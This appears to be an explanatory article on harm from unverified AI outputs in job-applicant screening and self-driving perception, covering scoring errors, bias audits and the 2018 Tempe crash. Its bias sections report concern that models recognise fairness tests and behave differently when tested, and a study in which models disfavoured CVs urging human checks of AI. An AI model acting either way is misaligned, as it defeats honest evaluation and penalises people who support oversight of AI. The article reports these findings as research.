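# How unverified AI outputs cause harm in hiring and autonomous driving

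## What hiring tools and driving systems output, and what it means to verify it

Many employers use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort job applications, and many vehicles use it to recognise what is on the road and steer accordingly. In both settings, a model's output, such as a score or a label, affects a person, sometimes before anyone has checked it against the facts. Two invented cases illustrate this.

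A hospital advertises for a payroll administrator and receives 1,000 applications. One applicant has done the same work for six years at a smaller employer, under the title "office coordinator". The hospital's screening tool (software that scores, ranks, filters or recommends applicants) scores that title low and ranks her 400th. The recruiters open only the top 100 files. She gets a rejection email, and neither she nor the hospital learns that she was suitable.

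Software is driving a car along a city street at 50 km/h. A man stands at the edge of the lane with his back to the traffic, unloading a van. The cameras record him, but the software classifies him as a stationary object, as it would a bollard. It plans a path close past him without slowing down, and he steps backwards into the lane.

### From an application to a score

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), describes how automated recruitment usually works in *Here's what jobseekers need to know about automated recruitment decisions* (2026). The applicant submits a CV or answers questions, sometimes from a chatbot. The employer's system checks the material for certain words, skills or qualifications and scores, ranks or filters the application. High scorers may go on to an interview, while applicants below a set cutoff may be rejected before any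 recruiter has looked at their applications.

CVs are only one possible input. Among the employers it questioned, the ICO found tools that score written answers and interview transcripts, tools that assess how applicants behave in games, and tools that evaluate the language and tone of speech in video interviews to predict personality, according to its *Key findings*. A common output is a "fit" score. As the ICO explains in *Meaningful human involvement*, recruiters set weights for the features they want, such as adaptability, and an algorithm combines them. In its simplest form the calculation is a weighted sum:

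score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Each x is the tool's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how strongly the applicant shows a feature, and each w is the weight of that feature. Suppose the hospital gives weights of 0.5 to relevant experience, 0.3 to software skills and 0.2 to qualifications. The tool estimates the office coordinator at 0.2, 0.9 and 0.8 on these features, so her score is 0.53. If it had correctly estimated her experience at 0.9, her score would have been 0.88. Real tools can be much less transparent. For example, a language model that turns an entire CV into a single number gives a recruiter no separate estimates to inspect.

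A rank drops information that a score keeps, since a candidate in 400th place could be a near miss in a strong field or a poor match in a weak one. A recommendation, or a red, amber or green label like the one in an ICO case study, keeps even less.

### From sensors to steering

A driving system has more stages than a hiring tool, and they run continuously. Perception detects, classifies and tracks the objects around the vehicle. In a 2025 talk published by AI Engineer, a Waymo researcher described the next two stages as prediction, which forecasts what those objects will do, and planning, which chooses turns, acceleration and steering. Control then converts the plan into commands to the steering, motor and brakes.

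Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, describes its current driving system in *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One component combines data from cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) to produce a list of objects. Another, trained using Google's Gemini model, handles rare scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead. A decoder uses both results to predict how other road users will behave and generate possible paths. Engineers train these parts together, so the stages are less separate than the outline suggests. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think* describes much the same approach at Tesla and at the British company Wayve. The sensors differ, though. In a letter to Tesla, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, refers to the company's move to a vision-only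 system in 2021 (NHTSA, 2026).

Each stage works from the previous stage's output. In the invented example, the only error is the label "bollard". Given that label, the forecast that the object will stay put is reasonable, the path past it is sensible, and the car follows that path exactly.

### Who is expected to watch the road

The kind of driving system determines whether a person is there to prevent a wrong label from causing a collision. The standard vocabulary for these systems comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), published by SAE International, an association of engineers. It defines six levels, which differ in how they divide the driving task between person and machine.

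| Level | SAE's name | Steering and speed | Watching the road and responding | Taking over when the system cannot continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | System does one, driver the other | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | System | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | System | A person who must be ready |
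| 4 | High driving automation | System | System | System, within set conditions |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System | System, wherever a person could drive |

SAE reserves the name "driver assistance" for Level 1, but people often use it more broadly. The systems that matter most for crashes are at Level 2, where the car steers and brakes but a human driver must supervise at all times. The best-known example is Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that FSD changes lanes and makes turns, but the driver still has to monitor the road. Tesla added the word "Supervised" after California regulators alleged that its marketing misled buyers about what the software could do. PAVE's public handout *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that at Levels 0 to 2 you are driving "even if your feet are off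 the pedals".

An automated driving system does all the driving within set conditions, which may limit it to certain districts, speeds or weather. SAE uses the term for Levels 3 to 5. Waymo's taxis are at Level 4, and their passengers do not have to watch anything. If the taxi cannot continue, the system must bring it to a stable stop by itself, though remote staff may help it carry on, for instance by confirming that the object ahead is an empty bag. At Level 3, a person must respond to a takeover request, and the system need only keep driving for "at least several seconds" after the request.

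SAE's levels specify whose job it is to notice the man beside the van, but not whether anyone will notice him. A driver who neglects the road at Level 2 is still the driver and still responsible for watching it.

### Error, decision and harm

An error is an output that does not match the fact it describes or predicts. For the man beside the van, any bystander could confirm the fact at that moment. A screening score is harder to judge because it predicts how well someone would do a job, and rejecting the applicant removes the best chance of finding out. An independent reading of the file or a work sample can substitute for the missing evidence. Either way, someone first has to decide what counts as suitable.

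Some suitable applicants will also be rejected because there are too few jobs. The ICO gives the example of a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. If 500 applicants were suitable, even a flawless ranking would leave 400 of them without a job. Rejecting a suitable applicant, known as a false rejection, therefore doesn't prove that the tool made an error. In the office coordinator's case, the tool did make an error, because it underestimated her experience.

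A decision is the choice of what to do in response to an output, such as whether to reject or invite an applicant, or whether to brake or hold speed. A person or software can make it. British data protection law uses the word more narrowly. For the ICO, a decision follows some consideration or analysis, so a yes-or-no question that filters out people without the right to work in the UK enforces a static rule and doesn't count as a decision. The wider sense works better for tracing harm, because the filter ends the application whether or not it counts as a decision.

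A harm is a setback to someone's health, property, livelihood or legal rights. The OECD's *Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024) separates actual harm from potential harm, which it calls a hazard. Its definition of an AI incident, reproduced by beSpacific, covers harm that follows directly or indirectly from the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system, including injury, breaches of rights and damage to property. The definition of harm used here also names livelihood because an unintentional mistake that costs a suitable applicant a job does not fit neatly into the OECD's list.

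An error does not always cause harm. If a car's software labels a pedestrian a bollard while the car is waiting at a red light, then corrects the label half a second later when it has a clearer view, the pedestrian is unharmed. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines an error as a part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and notes that many errors never reach the system's external state.

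Harm can also occur without any model error. An employer might tell its tool to remove everyone over 55, in a country that forbids age discrimination in hiring. Even if the tool works out every age and applies the rule correctly, it unlawfully excludes the older applicants. An accuracy test would find nothing wrong, because it checks only the model and not the employer's rule. Avižienis and colleagues also account for such cases, because in their scheme a system can fail when its specification did not adequately describe its purpose. The OECD's word "use" covers them too.

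### Verification before, during and after

Verification means checking an output, or the system that produces it, against evidence other than the output itself. It can happen before release, when the decision is made, or afterwards, and its timing determines what it can achieve.

Before release, developers run the system on cases whose answers they already know. Waymo uses a simulator that generates collisions, bad weather and complicated junctions. A hiring tool's developer or buyer can run it on past applications and compare selection rates between groups to check for adverse impact (a markedly lower selection rate for one group than for another). The ICO met only a few employers that regularly reviewed outcomes for bias and made sure that developers had tested for fairness. Tests before release estimate how often a system goes wrong, say in two of every hundred cases, but don't identify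 which cases it will get wrong. The ICO similarly notes that specialists who help design scoring models do so long before the model scores real applicants, so their work cannot change a specific outcome.

Only a check at the time of the decision can stop a particular error from doing harm. For example, a recruiter can read the CV behind a low score, or a driver can look up and brake. Software can do some of this checking too. Waymo's vehicles have a separate validation layer that checks each path the main model proposes. In hiring, this check is often missing. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers are likely relying on solely automated decisions, with no person meaningfully involved.

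Checks made afterwards look for patterns and causes, but they usually come too late to help the person in the original case. Waymo runs a model called the Critic over its driving logs to flag poor behaviour, and engineers use the flagged events to retrain the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise distinguishes real-time human oversight, which corrects single outputs, from systemic oversight, which often uses data gathered over days or weeks to prevent future harm.

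A check is more useful when its evidence is more independent of the system being checked. Waymo builds its driving software, simulator and Critic on one underlying model and presents this as a strength, but it also creates a risk that all three will miss the same errors. Some of the evidence is independent of that model, because a simulated scene has a known layout and a log records what an object identified as a bollard did next.

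A confidence score has no such outside source, because the model computes it from the same images and with the same learned parameters as the label. If the training data contained few people bent over behind van doors, that gap can cause the model both to mislabel the man beside the van and to give the wrong label a high confidence, such as 0.97.

Engineers call a model well calibrated if its confidence matches its record, so that for every value p:

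P(output is correct | confidence = p) = p

A system's confidence figures can be shown to be calibrated only by comparing many outputs with known answers, and that comparison is the verification. Even when the figures are calibrated, about three in every hundred outputs rated 0.97 will be wrong. The figure doesn't identify which ones, and the error rate holds only in conditions like those of the test. Low confidence is still a useful reason to pass a case to a person, but this misses errors made with high confidence. In the hospital's case, a reference from the office coordinator's employer could correct her score, but a confidence figure calculated from the same CV could not.

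Driving systems have a version of this problem when glare, fog or dust makes their sensing unreliable. They have to detect this themselves, a function known as degradation detection. NHTSA is currently investigating Tesla over an alleged defect in FSD, a failure to detect its own degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

### How the two sectors differ

At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres every second, so a check on the label "bollard" has to finish almost at once. Hiring has no such limit, and a recruiter could in principle spend an hour on each file. But with 10,000 applications, even five minutes on each adds up to more than 800 hours of work. An employer can choose to pay for that time, but money can't buy a moving car more time to check a label.

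A crash leaves damage, witnesses and, in the United States, often a federal report number. NHTSA's letter to Tesla lists these numbers, where available, for the nine crashes under investigation. A wrongly rejected applicant, however, gets an email that looks like every other rejection. Even the ICO's inquiry did not cover outcomes and describes only potential harms. The job site Indeed warns employers that AI shortlists can include people who do not meet the standard and exclude people who do, but employers interview only the people on the shortlist, so they see only the first kind of mistake. On the road, too, errors go unseen unless they cause harm. If the man had stayed where he was, only someone searching the logs would have found the wrong label.

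Unlike a fatal crash, a rejected job application can be reopened. In the UK, applicants have the right to contest a solely automated decision and ask for a person to review it, but they can only do so if they know the decision was automated. The ICO found that many employers did not realise they were making automated decisions and so had not told applicants. By the time anyone complains, the job may have gone to someone else.

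Errors in driving and hiring also harm different people. A driver who supervises a Level 2 system is in danger if it makes a mistake, so they have a personal reason to keep checking it. Everyone nearby is in danger too, including pedestrians, who didn't choose the system. In hiring, the applicant bears nearly all of the loss. The employer misses a good candidate but fills the post with someone else and has no occasion to notice, so a recruiter who doesn't check the 400th file faces no consequences.

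## How a screening score becomes a rejection

There are usually four steps between a CV and a rejection. Software extracts the text, a model scores it, the employer applies a cutoff to the scores or the ranking, and a recruiter opens some of the files above the cutoff. An error can enter at any step, and it becomes final once nobody has a reason to look at the file again, which can be days before the rejection email goes out.

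### From CV text to score

Before a model can score a CV, software has to convert it into plain text. The conversion can put columns and text boxes in the wrong order, so that a job title appears beside another job's dates. Wording can also lower a score, as when the hospital's office coordinator lost points for her job title although her work matched the vacancy.

Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, measured how much a CV's presentation alone can change the way language models compare candidates. They invented 102 candidates for 17 occupations and wrote each one's CV in five versions: a standard bulleted CV, a wordier one, one in paragraphs, one in AI-polished prose, and one with damage typical of file conversion. An automatic check removed versions that altered the facts. Language models then scored every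 CV separately, and the researchers compared the scores of pairs of candidates. Switching both candidates in a pair from the standard version to another changed the result in 28.5% to 45.6% of cases, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, conversion damage changed 47% of results and extra wordiness changed 25%.

These rates overstate the harm somewhat. A pair that went from a tie to a narrow lead counted as changed, and some changes corrected an earlier mistake. The models were also small, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to larger ones. With simple keyword matching, only 4% to 5% of results changed, but the stronger candidate came out ahead less than half the time.

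The next error can come from the score itself. For *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) wrote CVs that exactly met the listed requirements for 14 jobs in India. They then removed up to three required qualifications or added up to three preferred ones, which gave 210 CVs. Four recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, judged each CV 20 times in several formats. Scores out of 100 reflected the changes better than a choice between "shortlist" and "reject". For a software engineering job, MiniMax-M3's average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when three required qualifications were removed, but it still shortlisted the CV every time. When asked to check the qualifications one by one, MiniMax-M3 detected only 26% of the missing ones and DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87%.

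The same score also means different things depending on which model gave it. Roy and colleagues found the score that best separated each model's "shortlist" answers from its "reject" answers: 53 for MiniMax-M3, 56 for Nemotron-3-Ultra, and 73 for both DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-OSS-120B. If an employer switched from GPT-OSS-120B to MiniMax-M3 and kept its cutoff at 73, it would start rejecting people whom the new model would shortlist if asked directly.

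### What a cutoff does

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job and 100 of them are suitable. The screening tool passes 80% of the suitable applicants and 10% of the rest. The recruiter has time to open 50 of the files that pass and takes them in no particular order.

| | Suitable | Not suitable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Above the cutoff | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Files the recruiter opens (average) | 23.5 | 26.5 | 50 |

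The last row follows from the share of suitable people among those who pass:

50 × 80/170 ≈ 23.5

So the recruiter sees about 23 or 24 suitable people. The tool wrongly screens out 20 others, and about 56 more pass but go unread because the recruiter runs out of time. The employer still does much better than it would without the tool, since 50 files picked at random from all 1,000 would include only five suitable people.

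The tool is also partly responsible for the loss to limited time. A perfect tool would pass only the 100 suitable applicants, and the recruiter would see 50 of them. Here, unsuitable applicants take up more than half of the recruiter's reading time. If the tool passed 5% of them instead of 10%, the recruiter would see 32 suitable people. Raising the pass rate for suitable applicants from 80% to 90% would increase the number to only 25. An employer with little reading time therefore gains more from keeping unsuitable people out than from letting more suitable people in, even though the second change would do more for the 20 suitable people below the cutoff.

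Many recruiters would start at the top of a ranked list instead. In that case the real cutoff is 50th place, whatever the official pass mark, and small errors in the score can decide who gets read. Suppose an applicant deserves a score m points above the cutoff, and the tool's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. If the cutoff stays fixed, the chance that she falls below it is:

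P(below the cutoff) = Φ(−m/5)

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which gives the share of a bell curve below a given value. An applicant who deserves to score 10 points above the cutoff has about a 2% chance of scoring below it. With the tool equally accurate, the chance rises to 16% for an applicant who deserves to be 5 points above the cutoff and 42% for one who deserves to be 1 point above.

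When many applicants have similar scores, a small error can also move someone many places. If ten applicants have each score near 50th place, a two-point error moves someone about 20 places. The same error at rank 700 doesn't affect who makes the top 50. An applicant can also be rejected because of an error in someone else's score. If the tool overrates someone and lifts them into the top 50, the person who should have been 50th drops out even if her own score is correct.

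Some tools rank applicants by comparing them directly, and the order in which the model reads the CVs can affect the result. Roy and colleagues found that all four models they tested picked the stronger of two CVs more often when it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time when it came first. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five other models on lists of four applicants and found a small advantage for the one listed first, worth about a tenth of a place. Because the favoured position differs between models and set-ups, an employer can't rely on a standard correction and would have to run each comparison in several orders and average the results.

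### What the recruiter sees

For applicants above the cutoff, the recruiter may see a score, a rank and sometimes a summary written by a language model. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) generated nearly one million such summaries with four small or older models, changing only the name on each CV. The factual sentences stayed largely the same. The closing sentence, which assessed the applicant's fit for the job, varied slightly with the name, mostly in a small number of extreme cases. No group consistently fared worse, so a check of group averages could miss individual applicants who got worse summaries.

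A recruiter who opens a file can catch an error, although in one experiment people often went along with biased recommendations unless the bias was obvious (University of Washington, 2025). If an applicant scores below the cutoff, the recruiter has no such chance, and nothing prompts anyone to reopen the file. The 56 suitable people who passed but whose files went unread are in much the same position once the employer fills the job.

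### Low validity and bias

Two different faults can put a suitable applicant below the cutoff. A score has low validity if it does not track suitability. It is biased if it shifts with membership of a group, such as women or people over 55, when qualifications are the same:

bias = average score for group A − average score for group B, with equal qualifications

A tool can have either fault without the other. A tool that assigned scores at random would have no validity, but it would treat every group alike. A tool that ranked men correctly against men and women correctly against women, then took three points off every woman's score, could still do well on an overall test of accuracy. But a woman who deserved to be 5 points above the cutoff would be only 2 points above it, and under the bell curve used earlier, her chance of falling below it would rise from 16% to 34%. Many audits report a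 simple comparison of how many people from each group get through, which can't separate the two faults because the groups may also differ in their qualifications.

To measure validity, researchers need applicants they can already rank by merit. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) created such applicants for *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*. They collected 186 job descriptions and had two language models, Claude and Gemini, write CVs that met the requirements. The models then made stronger versions by adding one, two or three preferred qualifications, and weaker versions by removing required ones. Nine models had to pick the stronger CV in a pair but could decline to choose. The table shows how often they were right, with a range where results differed between CVs written by Claude and those written by Gemini.

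| Model | One qualification apart | Two apart | Three apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 97–99% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 93–98% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 94–96% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 93–97% | 96–99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 90–96% | 95–99% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 84–93% | 91–95% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 74–77% | 73–81% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50–59% | 74–90% | 86–97% |
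| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 66–77% | 76–88% |

The better models rarely fail when the difference between applicants is large. But applicants near a cutoff tend to be closely matched, and even the best of the nine models missed roughly one in ten such pairs.

In the median model, 93% of these failures were refusals to choose, and 7% were picks of the weaker CV. That is reassuring if the employer passes undecided cases to a person. But a tool that must rank every applicant has to break the tie somehow, and the stronger applicant may lose.

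The test was also easier than real screening. When Castleman and colleagues used anonymised real CVs from Reddit, accuracy fell by an average of 9 percentage points. All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. In November 2026, Roy and colleagues used a similar design on newer open-weight models and found that they still overlooked missing qualifications. Neither study shows how the newest proprietary models handle a difference of one qualification. Both studies measure whether a model recognises qualifications on paper, which only partly determine how well someone will do the job.

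### Names and gender

The best-known evidence of bias comes from a 2024 ranking audit at the University of Washington. The university's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024) reported that the models favoured white-associated names 85% of the time. Readers can easily mistake this figure for a statement about applicants.

*Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2025) tests whether AI screening favors some groups' names over others. The researchers put names associated with Black and white men and women on 554 real CVs and compared the CVs with 571 job descriptions. Three embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers, measured how similar each CV was to each job. The researchers took the most similar 10% as the shortlist and tested whether any group appeared in it significantly more often than expected, running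 one test for each model in each of nine occupations. White-associated names had the advantage in 85.1% of the tests for race and Black-associated names in 8.6%. Men's names had the advantage in 51.9% of the tests for gender and women's names in 11.1%. Black men never had an advantage over white men.

The percentages measure how consistent the pattern was, but not how many more white applicants reached the shortlist, because a test with a small gap counts the same as one with a large gap. The models were built to match documents, while most later audits put questions to chat models.

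Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a much larger audit of that second kind, citing the class action against the screening-software company Workday as one reason for it. They tested 14 models released between May 2023 and April 2026. Each model saw 24,024 pairs of applicants for real US entry-level jobs. The two applicants in a pair differed only in having a typically Black or a typically white name, and the model answered yes or no to a phone interview for each. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, only the white-named applicant got a yes in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The gap is the difference divided by the number of pairs:

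(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

This is slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at large US companies. None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white names. Nine favoured Black names, by between 0.4 and 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while most later models favoured women, by up to 5.8 points (Claude 3 Haiku). OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

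Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in training after 2023 reversed the bias. The results fit that explanation, but only one of the 14 models, GPT-3.5-turbo, came out in 2023, so the comparison includes just one older model. The reversed bias is also harmful, because a man whom a tool rejects because of his name has the same complaint as a woman rejected because of hers.

The most recent evidence, published by Vohra and Ravikiran in September 2026, shows even smaller effects. They tested five recent models on hiring, lending and medical triage: Claude Sonnet 5, Kimi K3, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra. The models rated applicants one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons between racial groups showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. In hiring, shortlisting rates for Black and white names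 differed by 0.2 percentage points, well within the margin of error. In the rankings, the advantage from being listed first was at least as large as any measured effect of race.

One objection is that models might recognise such tests and behave better than usual. When the four candidates differed only in name and the researchers asked the models what the exercise was for, the models usually said it was a test of fairness or bias. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore also ran less obvious versions that mixed strong and weak applicants. When asked an open question about these versions, the models called them fairness tests only 2% of the time, and the rankings still showed no significant racial gap. However, the hiring part used only 12 basic CVs, and the researchers mostly switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning.

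The white advantage found in the 2024 audit has not reappeared in tests of newer chat models. An employer's software may still run on an older model or on embeddings like those in the audit, so these tests don't show that every tool on the market is free of this bias. The result can also depend on what the employer asks the model. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo, 2026) found that models from 2023 and 2024 were more likely to hire a woman than a man with the same CV, but most of them suggested lower pay for her. Across all industries, the difference in pay was under 3 cents on the dollar.

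A name can change an individual applicant's score even when there is no group-wide gap. Roy and colleagues found no overall effect of surnames associated with India's Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, groups with special constitutional protection. But in one comparison, GPT-OSS-120B scored identical CVs 55 under the name "Pooja Nadar" and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy", on opposite sides of the cutoff of 73 that best matched the model's own decisions. The researchers chose this example afterwards as an extreme case, and other differences went in the opposite direction, so they cancel out in a group average.

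Names are also only one way a CV or interview reveals something about a person. In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash score interview transcripts from 100 Indian and 100 British or Irish jobseekers after removing identifying details. The Indian transcripts scored lower, while changing the names in them had no significant effect. The gap could reflect bias against a style of English, but the two groups also differed in age and experience, and their answers may have differed in quality. In *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*, Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) made a more controlled comparison by adding disability-related achievements, including an award and a scholarship, to a CV. These additions made the CV stronger, yet GPT-4 tended to rank the new version below the original. They tested only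 one person's CV and one model, which is now old.

More recent models can also react to applicants' opinions. In *LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance*, Mao, Guo and colleagues (2026) rewrote the introductions of 566 real CVs. One version stressed the need for people to check AI's work, and another did not mention AI. Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose the version that didn't mention AI more often than the other, by 62 percentage points. If there were no ties, it chose that version about 81% of the time. Gemini 3 Flash showed a similar preference. Differences in qualifications limited the effect when the models compared different people, but near a cutoff, where applicants are otherwise similar, a cautious sentence about AI could keep someone from getting an interview.

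### Amazon and iTutorGroup

Two older cases show why it helps to distinguish low validity, bias and harm. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, Reuters, 2018) describes a system that Amazon began building in 2014, which gave applicants one to five stars. Amazon's engineers trained its models on CVs the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. The system learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It also favoured verbs such as "executed" that were more common on male engineers' CVs.

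This was bias, because a word that signalled gender lowered the score even though it was unrelated to skill. Amazon removed the effect of the terms it had found, but that didn't guarantee that other signs of gender wouldn't affect the scores. The system also had poor validity, which removing the bias would not have fixed. According to Dastin's sources, it often recommended unqualified people for all sorts of jobs, and its results were close to random by the time Amazon abandoned it.

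It is less clear whether the errors harmed anyone. The sources said recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied on them alone. Amazon said recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". Reuters did not identify anyone Amazon rejected because of the tool.

The harm is much easier to trace in the iTutorGroup case, although there was no model error. The company hired people in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal laws against workplace discrimination, alleged that the company had programmed its application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. According to the EEOC (2023), the software rejected more than 200 applicants this way. The company denied the allegations but agreed to pay $365,000 to settle the case.

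One applicant exposed the rule by applying twice. HR Dive reports that she first gave her real date of birth and was immediately rejected. About a day later she sent the same information with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. Because she changed only the date of birth, her test isolated age as the cause, just as researchers' paired tests do with names. Few rejected applicants would think to apply again this way, and a more complicated tool might not give such a clear answer.

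On the definitions used here, the alleged rule was biased by both age and sex, since it would have rejected a woman of 57 but not a woman of 50 or a man of 57. It was also useless as a measure of suitability because it didn't assess teaching ability. But the software did what its instructions required. The case often appears in lists of AI failures, yet the law firm Seyfarth points out that the complaint described only an automatic age filter and did not mention AI or machine learning. The case resembles AI screening in its last step, when the software's output became a rejection before anyone had read the application.

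### Why false rejections leave no trace

An employer can't easily tell a good screening tool from a bad one, because it never observes how the people it rejected would have done. Suppose the tool that passes 80% of suitable applicants and 10% of the others were replaced by one that passes only 40% and 5%. From the same 1,000 applicants, the second tool would pass 85, of whom 40 are suitable. A recruiter who opened 50 of those files would again find 23 or 24 suitable people. The two tools would look equally good to the recruiter, even though the second rejects 60 suitable applicants and the first only 20.

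The employer can see that the second tool passes fewer people, but a short list could equally result from a stricter tool or weaker applicants. To find out which, someone would have to review rejected applicants. With the first tool, 20 of the 830 rejected applicants are suitable, or about one in 42. A recruiter would have to read around 415 randomly chosen files to find ten of them, which would take roughly 35 hours at five minutes a file. Even then, the recruiter would know only that they looked suitable on paper. To learn how they would perform, the employer would have to give some of them a work sample or hire them.

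Researchers face the same gap. Castleman and colleagues note that earlier studies judged a model's accuracy by whether it agreed with human raters or picked people whom employers had already hired. Both methods treat past human choices as correct, so a tool that repeated a recruiter's mistakes would score well. Castleman and colleagues avoid this by using artificial CVs and fixing in advance which applicant is stronger, but their method doesn't measure job performance.

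False rejections can also enter the data used to train the next tool. If the hospital trains a new model on its past decisions, the office coordinator's file will be an example of someone to reject. If it trains the model only on the performance of people it hired, the data will leave her out and contain few examples of successful administrators with her job title. In either case, the new tool may give the next office coordinator a low score too, and the hospital's own records will appear to support that score.

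## How a perception error becomes a collision

A rejected applicant's file seldom shows what went wrong, but an automated test vehicle logs how its software labels each object and when. After one of Uber's test vehicles killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, investigators could trace the error in steps of a few tenths of a second. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, but the software misclassified her, and the safeguards that should have caught the mistake failed.

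### Four ways perception can fail

Sometimes the software doesn't detect an object. A detector typically gives each possible object a score and drops those below a threshold. If the man unloading the van wears a dark coat that blends into the van's shadow, his score may be too low, and the detector drops him. The prediction software then doesn't forecast his movement, and the planning software treats the spot where he stands as empty road.

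A camera takes many pictures a second, but a detector that misses the man in one frame is much more likely to miss him in the next, because the coat and the shadow are the same in both. This makes a long run of misses more likely than it would be if each miss were independent. In that case, a detector that missed him in one frame out of ten would miss him ten times in a row only once in ten billion attempts.

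A misclassified object reaches the list under the wrong type. The software classified the man beside the van as a bollard, for example, and so predicted that he would stay still. Some misclassifications do no harm because the car would respond the same way to either type. A car that misclassifies a motorcycle as a bicycle will probably still leave it enough room.

The software can also lose an object between frames. A single image does not show movement, so the software has to link the detections in successive frames and work out a velocity from the change in position:

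velocity = (x₂ − x₁) / (t₂ − t₁)

Someone crossing the road at 1.4 m/s moves 0.7 metres in half a second, and software can calculate that speed by comparing the two positions. If it treats the second detection as a new object, it has no earlier position to compare, and the person appears to be standing still. Radar measures speed directly, but only towards or away from the sensor, so it helps little when someone is walking across the car's path. A car can therefore detect a person in every frame and still not predict that they will enter its lane.

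Finally, sensing can deteriorate without the software detecting it. Low sun, fog or dust may hide a car from the cameras. If the system detects the problem, it can slow down or warn the driver, but otherwise it treats the road as empty because no car is visible. A misclassification usually affects one object, while undetected degradation can hide everything ahead. A supervising driver also gets no warning to look more carefully.

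### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's experimental driving system hit a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). An operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise the system. The road had a 45 mph limit, and there was no crosswalk where the woman was crossing. It was dark, but streetlights lit the road.

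The SUV carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras. Radar was the first sensor to detect the woman, from about 107 metres (350 feet) away. The table is based on the log Uber gave the NTSB.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
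| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the SUV's lane |

The software never labelled her a pedestrian, and each time it changed her label, it stopped using her earlier positions. It then treated her as a new object with no history and usually forecast that she would stay where she was.

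When a label lasted long enough for some history to build up, the forecast was also wrong because Uber's software gave each type of object a typical goal. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was to travel along that lane, so the software predicted that the woman would move parallel to the SUV, although she was walking across its path. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software ignored it unless it was directly in the way. For about four seconds after the first detection, no predicted path entered the SUV's lane.

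The correct label might not have been enough. The software assigned pedestrians the goal of crossing only when they were near a crosswalk. Elsewhere, it could forecast a crossing from their observed speed and direction, but only if it kept detecting and labelling them as pedestrians. Uber had not designed the system to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although its operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such people.

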